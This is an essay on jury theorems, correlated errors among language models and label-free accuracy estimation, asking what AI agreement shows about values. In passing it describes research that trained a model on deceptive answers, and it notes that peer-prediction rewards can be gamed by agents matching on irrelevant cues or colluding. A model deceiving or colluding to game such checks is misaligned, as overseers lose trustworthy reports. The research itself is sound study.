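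Now suppose there is a probability *c* that all *n* agents simply repeat one shared judgment, which has the same competence *p* as each of them would have alone. Otherwise they judge independently. The factor becomes

$$\frac{c\,p+(1-c)\,p^{n}}{c\,(1-p)+(1-c)\,(1-p)^{n}}.$$

If ten agents are each right with probability 0.6, and there is a 30% chance that they all repeat one judgment, their unanimous agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, the same as a single agent's judgment. The ratio is so low because ten independent agents of this quality would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, whereas agents that repeat one judgment always agree. Seeing all ten agree therefore raises the probability of repetition from 30% to about 99%.

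Even a small chance of repetition matters, especially in larger groups. The table gives the factor for unanimous groups with a competence of 0.6.

| Chance that all repeat one judgment | 6 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 57.7 | 3,325 |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If there is a 1% chance that all the agents are repeating one judgment, agreement among twenty is weaker evidence than agreement among six. A split can also be stronger evidence than unanimity. Seven votes against three cannot occur if everyone repeats one judgment, so the agents must have judged independently, and the factor is $1.5^{4}$, or about 5. Real agents may share some errors but not others, so a split does not prove independence. But the more surprising a unanimous verdict would be among independent agents, the more it suggests a common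 cause.

### Effective group size

Partial dependence can be measured by the average correlation ρ between agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the average of *n* judgments has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

An average of independent judgments would have the same variance if the group contained only

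$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

agents. This is the *effective group size*. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of agents is worth more than five, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ.

Effective size measures how precise an average is, and it can overstate how strong unanimity is as evidence. In the repetition example, the correlation between two agents' errors equals *c*, so ten agents with a 30% chance of repetition have an effective size of 2.7. Yet their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one agent's verdict.

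### When the shared evidence misleads

Holding every common cause fixed doesn't rescue Condorcet's theorem, as Dietrich (2008) explains in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. Suppose we fix the evidence, the deliberation and even the courtroom temperature in a single criminal trial. The judges' votes are then independent, because only private factors, such as how well each judge slept, can make them vary. But whether the judges are competent in this trial depends on whether the evidence is misleading, as it would be if an innocent defendant broke down in nervous tears. An observer may see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and that most judges will convict. Their competence is then very high if the defendant is guilty and very low if not, and the observer can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

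Across all criminal trials, misleading evidence is the exception, so the judges are plausibly right more often than not. But their votes are no longer independent. If 99 of 100 judges are wrong about a case, the evidence was probably misleading, and the last judge is probably wrong too. Independence is plausible for a single trial with everything fixed, and competence is plausible across many trials, but the theorem needs both at once.

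In the earlier example of a culture that is right on 70% of questions, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, however many members vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a jury theorem that covers such cases. Larger groups still do better, as long as favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither side).

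Dietrich thinks that people are unlikely to be wrong most of the time across a natural range of questions, because anyone who noticed they were could start reversing their judgments. This is reassuring where people discover their mistakes, but someone with mistaken basic values may never do so.

Shared evidence similarly limits how reliable a majority can become. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share, and that each juror is more likely than not to read that evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading. The probability that the majority is correct therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

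For example, suppose the evidence points to guilt in 90% of cases where the defendant is guilty and in 10% of cases where the defendant is innocent, and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it correctly. If ten jurors all vote to convict, their votes multiply the odds of guilt by 7.8. Ten million unanimous votes would multiply them by 9. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of votes could justify more than 90% confidence, so a court that required 95% could never convict. In a jury of ten million, a 60–40 split for guilt would support guilt as strongly as a unanimous vote, because either result shows which way the evidence points.

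In Dietrich and List's other case, each juror adds information by viewing the crime scene from a different angle, as the chemists do by each running a new experiment, whereas jurors who study the same file add only more interpretations of it.

### When correlated voters still succeed

Some correlation is harmless. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large group of correlated voters almost certainly finds the truth under three conditions:

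1. **Identification.** Each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer.
2. **Limited randomness.** The average variance of the votes, σ, grows more slowly than the group.
3. **Weak average covariance.** The average covariance between different voters' errors, κ, shrinks to zero as the group grows.

The average vote has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa,$$

and under the last two conditions both terms vanish. The average vote then settles where the first condition places it, on the correct side. The result covers plurality voting and averaged estimates as well as majority rule.

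The worth of a group's agreement depends on how many other agents each agent's errors correlate with. Suppose each of a million agents has errors that correlate at 0.5 with those of 100 others and not at all with anyone else's. The group is still worth about 19,600 independent agents. Now suppose the million agents run on five models in equal numbers, with a correlation of 0.8 between agents on the same model and none between models. The average correlation is 0.16, so the group is worth only about six independent agents. Adding more copies in the same proportions never lowers that average, so for the group to be worth more, the number of separately developed models has to grow too.

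Pivato stresses that the covariance concerns voters' errors, not their votes. The distinction matters for *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), in which five models classified software packages. A calculation based on how often their votes coincided put their combined value at about 1.6 independent evaluations, but the models may have agreed partly because they were right. The same calculation would value five perfect models at exactly one evaluation, since they would always vote alike.

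Negatively correlated errors are better still, because they cancel out. If one agent tends to give liberty too much weight when another gives it too little, their average can be more accurate than that of two independent agents. But training models to lean in opposite directions would help only if the correct answer lay between their answers.

Pivato's theorem does not apply to models that all acquire the same bias in training. If their training is treated as fixed, the models' expected votes favor the wrong answer, which violates the theorem's first condition. If training is instead treated as something that could have gone differently, the models' errors are correlated, which violates the third condition.

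### Copies and repeated answers

Another copy of a model has the same training as the original, so without randomness it will give the same answer to the same question. With some randomness, asking many copies shows more precisely what the model tends to answer, but their answers all still depend on the same training.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling models improves accuracy when nobody can check the answers. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: Google's Gemma-3-4B, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The yes-or-no questions came from four sets:

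- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a scenario makes sense
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 forecasts of events that took place after the models' training data ended

The researchers collected 25 samples per question from each model for each type of response, at two temperature settings, for 375,000 responses in all. They applied five voting rules to each model's answers and to the 125 pooled votes of all five models. The rules included taking a simple majority, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the models expected each answer to be.

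The fifth was the *surprisingly popular* rule, which chooses whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people wrongly believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect 95% of others to say so. The 20% who know it is Harrisburg expect 80% to say Philadelphia. On average, people predict that Philadelphia will get 92% of the vote, but it gets only 80%, so the rule chooses Harrisburg. This works if a minority knows the truth and knows that most people don't.

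None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a majority vote raised the smaller gpt-oss model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left the largest Qwen model at 70%. On the forecasts, every method stayed near 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models did far worse than guessing, and the surprisingly popular rule was wrong so often on the pooled votes that its opposite was right 80% of the time. An appendix describes large gains from the rule on that test, but the results for individual models, which range from 8% to 29%, do not show them. Reversing the rule does not solve the problem, because its opposite did no better than chance on the other sets.

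These results are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam is also a special case, because it includes only questions that leading models had failed, which favours shared errors. On Com2Sense, majority voting cut the smaller gpt-oss model's accuracy from 62.5% to 39%. A drop that large requires close votes on many questions, yet the models' most common answers hardly ever changed between temperatures, so the scoring may explain part of the drop.

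The evidence that errors cluster is stronger. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also took 200 samples per problem on 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests, MATH and the harder AIME. Where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Across the four yes-or-no sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

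The most informative experiment for values used questions with no right answers. The researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told models to read each one and choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring as high as 0.35 on *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for B would not by itself raise the score. If each model used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they matched 51% of the time instead of 25%. Something in the strings moved different models towards the same letter, even though no letter was correct.

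In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), one model's repeated rough numerical estimates were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03) once its average answer to each question in that run was subtracted. This fits Dietrich's account, in which answers become independent once their common cause is held fixed. More samples from the model cannot remove its average error on a question, and other models often shared that error. Estimates from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent estimates.

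### Models from other developers

A second developer's model could add information, because that developer may use different text, methods and people to give feedback. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, in two large sets of multiple-choice results. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

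Sharing a developer raised the rate of matching by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. Some of the matching may come from the questions, since models with little else in common can pick the same plausible wrong option.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their measure is

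$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The score adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, and it also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. On ten-option questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree about 81% of the time, so an observed rate of 87% gives a score of about 0.31. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models with instruction training, and an unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

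Newer models' errors are strongly correlated too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI responses was better and compared their verdicts with reference labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between models in Google's Gemini family (0.40).

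The figure is even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research. Forecasters can also share errors without shared training, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

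| Task | Agents | Error correlation | Worth in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 10 judges built from 5 open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Safety preferences (PKU-SafeRLHF) | The same three leading models | 0.60 | 1.4 |
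| Forecasts | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Some pairs of models are less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models' deviations across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude's deviations had a correlation of only 0.12 with Gemini's. On forecasts, models from the same two companies had a correlation of 0.74. Dependence therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of question.

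Mixing strong and weak models can increase independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading and small open models, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the group's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% achieved by the three leading models from different companies on their own. Adding models with independent errors is of limited use if they make too many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a majority can be less accurate than the best single model. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

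Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of the dependence among accurate models. Suppose that 4% of the labels on two-option questions are wrong, and that two models independently make genuine errors on 4% of questions. Each model will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, because both are marked wrong when they correctly contradict a bad label. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested the weaker open judges, which made far more genuine errors. The figure of 0.56 for the leading models may therefore overstate how often they are wrong together.

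### Agents with different experience

A second copy of a model can still add information if the two copies have been used in different places. A copy that has spent a year talking to patients in one hospital has evidence that a copy in another hospital lacks, if it keeps a record of what they told it.

Shared training limits what agents can learn by pooling their estimates. Suppose each agent estimates the share of patients who would rather have privacy than faster treatment. Because each agent meets different patients, its estimate has a private error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The agents also run on the same model, which tends to misread polite answers, and this adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 5 points. One agent's total error has a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Averaging the estimates of a hundred agents reduces this to 5.1, but adding more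 agents on the same model can't bring it below 5. Agents built on other models could help if they misread patients in different ways.

The patients' answers are direct evidence of what people value, but on a moral realist's view they cannot establish which effects matter. Even copies with very different experience may have only one source for their view of which effects matter.

### From factual errors to values

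Almost all of these measurements concern questions with known answers. Researchers can't calculate a correlation between errors without knowing which judgments are errors, and on disputed moral questions they don't know. The closest case is PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about the safety of AI responses. On 300 pairs from it, the three leading models matched the labels 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 68% of the time. An "error" here means a departure from the recorded preference, so when all three models departed from it together, they may have shared a bias or been right.

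Models' judgments could be less independent of each other on values than on facts. Developers deliberately shape their models' values, often with similar feedback and similar rules about harm, and human writers may share evolved intuitions that have no link to moral truth, as Street argues. But the models' judgments could also be more independent on values. Much of what people write about a popular myth repeats the same mistake, whereas their writing on euthanasia or property contains strong arguments on several sides. Developers can also choose different principles for their models to follow.

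Several experiments could help to settle this:

- **Compare models before and after feedback.** If models from different developers agree on a value only after this training, the feedback is probably the common cause.
- **Separate the training text.** Researchers could train models on writing from different languages, periods or moral traditions, with no shared feedback. Agreement that survived would need another explanation, though it could still be a bias common to all human writers.
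- **Ask questions with nothing at stake.** Models could choose which of two invented greetings is more respectful, when the descriptions give no reason to prefer either. Consistent agreement would reveal a shared lean, as it did with the random strings.

Until someone runs such tests, a reader should usually count agreement among today's leading models as little more than one model's opinion. That opinion should still move an undecided reader to 60% confidence in their answer if the models' competence on the question is 0.6, and toward the opposite answer if their competence is below one half.

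Agreement on a verdict deserves more weight when the models' training made that verdict unlikely. Suppose a model's training leads it to endorse a strict privacy rule 95% of the time if the rule is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the rule is right by only 1.06. A rejection is twice as likely if the rule is wrong, so it doubles the odds that the rule is wrong. If three such models from different developers all reject the rule, their rejections multiply those odds by 8 if the models judged independently and by 2 if they share a single judgment. These figures assume that the models' verdicts depend at least slightly on whether the rule is right.

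## Whether competence can be measured without an answer key

Researchers could measure how often models make the same mistakes on law exams or forecasts because they had an *answer key*, a set of correct answers known independently of the agents being tested. Nobody has one for disputed questions about values. Yet anyone who applies Condorcet's theorem to a group needs to know whether its members do better than chance. Statisticians have found that the pattern of agreement among independent judges reveals a lot about their competence, but not whether they do better or worse than chance.

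### Estimating accuracy from agreement

People who compile medical records make mistakes, and often nobody can find out what the true entry was. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The analyst first guesses the true answers, for example by taking the majority answer in each case, and counts how often each observer disagrees with them. The analyst then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

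A short derivation explains why this can work. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions with competences *a* and *b*, which are the same whichever answer is correct, and that they are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

$$q=ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

$$2q-1=4ab-2a-2b+1=(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

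The quantity $2a-1$ is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Two judges are not enough, because this is one equation with two unknowns. If they agree 68% of the time, both could be right 80% of the time, or one could be right 95% of the time and the other 70%. A third judge, with competence *c*, adds two more equations, which together give

$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{(2q_{ab}-1)(2q_{ac}-1)}{2q_{bc}-1}.$$

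If judges A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%, then A, B and C could be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Both solutions fit because calculating the judges' accuracy involves taking a square root, which can be positive or negative.

### Eighty per cent or twenty

If three judges are each right with probability $a$, and each pair agrees 68% of the time, then $(2a-1)^2=0.36$. So $2a-1$ is 0.6 or −0.6, which means the judges' shared accuracy is either 80% or 20%. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) uses the same three-way method and notes that it recovers accuracies only "up to sign".

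More questions would not help determine whether the judges are right 80% or 20% of the time. If every correct answer were swapped for its opposite, a judge who had been right 80% of the time would be right 20% of the time, but the votes would stay the same, with all three judges agreeing on 52% of questions. Dawid and Skene's method will arrive at 80% if it starts from the majority's answers and 20% if it starts from the minority's, and both results fit the votes equally well. The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer legislators' competence from how often legislatures agree.

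Telling whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong requires information beyond their votes, such as how often "yes" is correct. If the judges are right 80% of the time and "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions, each judge says "yes" 62% of the time. Judges who are right only 20% of the time would vote the same way if "yes" were correct for just 30% of the questions. Anyone who knows that "yes" is usually correct can therefore rule out 20% accuracy.

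Known answers also work, and the analyst needs very few of them because only two possibilities remain. The probability that all three judges get a question right is 0.512 if their competence is 0.8 and 0.008 if it is 0.2. If they all get a single known question right, the result therefore favours the higher figure by 64 to 1. This assumes that the judges are as competent on the known question as on the others.

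### When the judges share a source

A common cause makes the problem worse. Suppose three judges each follow their culture's view 80% of the time, independently of one another. They still agree 68% of the time, but the 80% now measures how often they match their culture. If the culture is right on a share *s* of questions, each judge's competence is

$$0.8s+0.2(1-s)=0.2+0.6s,$$

which can be anything from 20% to 80%. The votes look the same whatever *s* is. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) similarly notes that its model, in which groups of classifiers may share a hidden influence, is in general not identifiable.

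When some judges share a source and others don't, the formula can give absurd results. Suppose two copies of a model always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, and a third, independent model is also right 60% of the time. The copies agree with each other on every question and with the third model on 52%. The formula puts the copies' competence at 100% and the third model's at 52%. An analyst with an answer key could count each model's correct answers and would get 60% for all three.

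Four judges allow a partial check. Write $d_{ij}$ for $2q_{ij}-1$, where $q_{ij}$ is how often judges *i* and *j* agree. If the judges are independent, then

$$d_{12}d_{34}=d_{13}d_{24}=d_{14}d_{23}.$$

This equality would fail if two of the four were copies of each other, but it would still hold if a single cause affected all four in the same way. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that, under standard independence assumptions, its estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that these assumptions may roughly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or independent sources of information. Isolated AI models have not communicated, but their training text overlaps heavily.

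### What a culture treats as correct

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they study a community whose beliefs they do not yet know. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed *cultural consensus theory*, a way to work out both the community's answers to a set of questions and how well each informant knows them. The theory assumes that all the informants share one set of correct answers, that they answer independently given those answers, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question.

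In their model, an informant knows an answer with probability *D* and otherwise guesses. With two options, *D* equals $2a-1$, so the model uses the same equation as above. Romney and colleagues avoid the 80-or-20 problem by not allowing *D* to be negative, so informants cannot do worse than chance. The model then needs few informants; if *D* averages 0.7, nine are enough to classify at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

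In a test of the method, 41 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Estimates of each student's competence based only on agreement among the students correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on the claim that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. With responses from only four of the students, the method recovered 37 answers.

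The method can also show that a community has no shared answers. In Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or non-contagious. A single factor explained most of the pattern of agreement, as the theory requires, and *D* averaged 0.82. When 23 people judged which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, no single factor stood out, and some people's answers ran against the others'. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people shared no coherent set of beliefs about remedies.

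The theory is meant to identify the answers that a culture treats as correct, which need not be true. For example, 17 of the 24 Guatemalans said that polio was not contagious. If informants had average competence, the model would give that answer a probability close to 1 on a 17–7 split. The result would accurately describe what people there believed, even though polio is contagious.

This makes the theory well suited to conventionalism, the view that a community's shared norms are the correct answers for that community. A researcher could use it to find out which ways of disciplining children a town considers acceptable. Romney and colleagues cite a study that used how closely people matched such shared values to predict whether their families used corporal punishment. But the theory cannot show that the town is right. In a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery, an abolitionist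 would have seemed to know the culture badly. The theory also excludes questions of personal preference, so it does not fit majoritarianism, which allows people to want different things.

If the theory were applied to AI agents, it would recover the answers that the agents tend to share. A built-in bias common to all of them could easily produce the single strong factor that counts as a sign of shared knowledge under the theory.

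### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

So far, we have assumed that the judges report what they think. If they have a reason to lie or to make no effort, someone without an answer key also needs a way to reward honesty. *Peer prediction* rewards each report for how well it helps predict what the other judges will report.

Suppose two judges each see evidence that points to the correct answer 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The chance that the second judge will say "yes" is 50% before the first reports, and rises to 68% if the first honestly says "yes". Under one scoring rule, the first judge's score is the logarithm of the probability of the second judge's actual answer after the first report, minus the logarithm of that answer's probability before it. In base 2, the score is $\log_2(0.68/0.5)\approx0.44$ if the second judge agrees and $\log_2(0.32/0.5)\approx-0.64$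 otherwise. If the second judge is honest, an honest first judge averages about 0.10, and one who always reports the opposite averages about −0.30.

When people report honestly, their average score is the *mutual information* between the two reports, which measures how much knowing one report helps predict the other. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a family of methods that pay people this amount, so that anyone who hides or distorts information earns less.

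These methods reward people for reporting their evidence honestly, whether or not that evidence is good. If the judges' evidence pointed to the wrong answer 80% of the time, honest judges would still agree 68% of the time and earn the same scores as judges whose evidence pointed to the right answer 80% of the time. Everyone could swap the labels "yes" and "no" for equal pay even under the strongest guarantee in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Honest reports lead to the truth only if the evidence depends on the truth and we know in which direction.

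### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Peer prediction also has *uninformative equilibria*, in which everyone ignores the evidence and nobody can gain by being the only one to use it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use the example of students grading one another's essays. If a student earns a point whenever two grades match, careful students who agree 68% of the time earn 0.68 points per essay on average, but students who all call every essay good earn a full point without reading anything.

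Some methods fix this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. When everyone always says "good", expected agreement is 100%, so they earn nothing. Careful students who call half the essays good and agree on 68% of them earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. But students can instead call every long essay good and every short one bad. Their grades then always match, and if half the essays are long, chance agreement is still 50%, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

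Gao and colleagues prove that if people can all see a common signal that takes little effort to observe, no method that calculates rewards from reports alone, without knowing how the signals are distributed, can guarantee that everyone earns most by reporting the useful evidence. AI agents rewarded for matching one another's moral judgments could likewise agree by relying on tone, for instance by approving whichever option sounds kinder or more cautious.

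Occasional checks by a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, change students' incentives. Gao and colleagues compare using these checks alone to combining them with peer prediction. Under the checks-only scheme, students earn a reward for matching the trusted grade when there is one and a fixed reward otherwise. For the methods they examined, this scheme required fewer trusted grades than the combination and gave each student a reason to be honest whatever the others did. The trusted grades can contain random errors but must be unbiased, which is hard to establish when nobody agrees on who can be trusted to judge values.

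### When the minority knows more

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same idea in its "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

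They show that votes and confidence are not enough, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Two questions in their model ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
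| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The predictions differ because the model's voters know what share of people would say "yes" in each case. About 95% would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% if it were not. Voters who are unsure predict a figure between these two, so the actual 67% is lower than they predict. For Columbia, the figures are 67% if it is the capital and 17% if it is not, so the actual 67% is higher than they predict.

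In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Later tests on language models were much less successful.

Prelec and colleagues recommend the rule for claims that nobody can verify, but it may not work for moral claims. It avoids the 80-or-20 problem only by relying on voters' knowledge of what people would think if the claim were true and if it were false. To apply it to eating meat, people would need some idea of how many would call it wrong if it were wrong, and how many would if it were not. On many versions of moral realism, one of these cases is impossible, and nobody has observed how opinion differs between them. Suppose 30% of people say that eating meat is wrong, when the average prediction was 20%. The rule would select "wrong", but perhaps the prediction was low only because vegetarians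 talk about their views less than others expect.

Even if voters have this knowledge, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the available evidence, which Prelec and colleagues acknowledge can be false if the evidence is misleading.

### Consensus as a check on language models

Several recent proposals use agreement to validate language models' answers. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2025), four models each wrote roughly 100 advanced probability questions with four possible answers. The three models that had not written a question then answered it. All three chose the same answer to 74% of Gemini's questions and 73% of Claude's, but only 50% of Llama's.

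In the study, "reliability" is how often the majority's answer matched that of the model that wrote the question. It ranged from 67% for Llama's questions to 88% for Claude's. Nobody checked these answers against a proof or an expert's solution, so the figures measure only agreement among four models, the three that answered and the one that wrote the question.

Four options can remove the 80-or-20 ambiguity if wrong answers are spread evenly. Two independent judges of equal competence would then agree with probability

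$$a^2+\frac{(1-a)^2}{3}.$$

If the judges agree on 68% of four-option questions, the only competence that fits is about 82%, because judges who are usually wrong would rarely choose the same wrong answer. But models often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When nearly all the errors fall on one wrong answer, a four-option question behaves much like a two-option one.

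*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends using the most common answer among several independently trained models, and identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition for this to work. Nobody can directly check whether the models' errors are uncorrelated on disputed moral questions.

Another proposal, from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), is to run one model's answer through a second model and measure how unlikely the text is under the second model, or how uncertain that model's predictions are. This is meant to catch answers that are confident but wrong, and it can if the second model does not share the mistake. If both models have the same bias, the second would give the wrong answer a high probability too.

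*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second answer gets a high score if it makes the first easier to predict. The idea is that a well-informed model can often anticipate where others will go wrong, but not the reverse.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the loss, although the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on these scores worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct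 answers only to measure the results.

This is impressive evidence that peer prediction can reverse deliberate deception. But the theory defines an honest answer as the one the model privately holds, correct or not. Honesty restored accuracy here because the original model could already answer many of the questions correctly. If models' sincere moral judgments were right 20% of the time, making them perfectly honest would still leave them wrong 80% of the time. The theory also assumes either that the models share a prior or that there are many models with varied priors, and it does not cover models that collude.

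Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method. For values, the difficulty is deciding which examples to trust.

### Partial answer keys for values

The most obvious test cases are questions whose answers almost everyone is certain of, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A conventionalist holds that near-universal agreement in a community is enough to make these answers correct there. A moral realist has to assume that such widely shared certainty tracks the moral facts. An expressivist can use these cases only to find out whether a model shares our attitudes.

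These cases would expose a model whose values were completely reversed, but they reveal much less about its competence on disputed questions. Suppose the training text is so one-sided on the easy cases that models get 99% of them right, however competent they are on the hard ones. A model would then have a 61% chance of getting all of 50 easy cases right whether it was right on 80% or 20% of hard cases, so a perfect score would not be evidence for either figure over the other. A key of this kind would also contain any prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

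Moral claims often have factual consequences that researchers can check. If a model recommends longer prison sentences because they will reduce crime, researchers can find out whether crime falls where sentences become longer. Checking these consequences is compatible with every view of values, because it tests only the factual part of the model's reasoning. For the same reason, it cannot show which values are right. Maya and Leo, who agreed on how many lives a curfew would save but not on how much weight to give liberty, would get the same score.

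Consistency tests need even fewer assumptions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints to estimate classifiers' accuracy. If an object can belong to only one category and the classifiers' answers put it in two, at least one answer must be wrong. On four real datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But the method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, which is the point in doubt for values.

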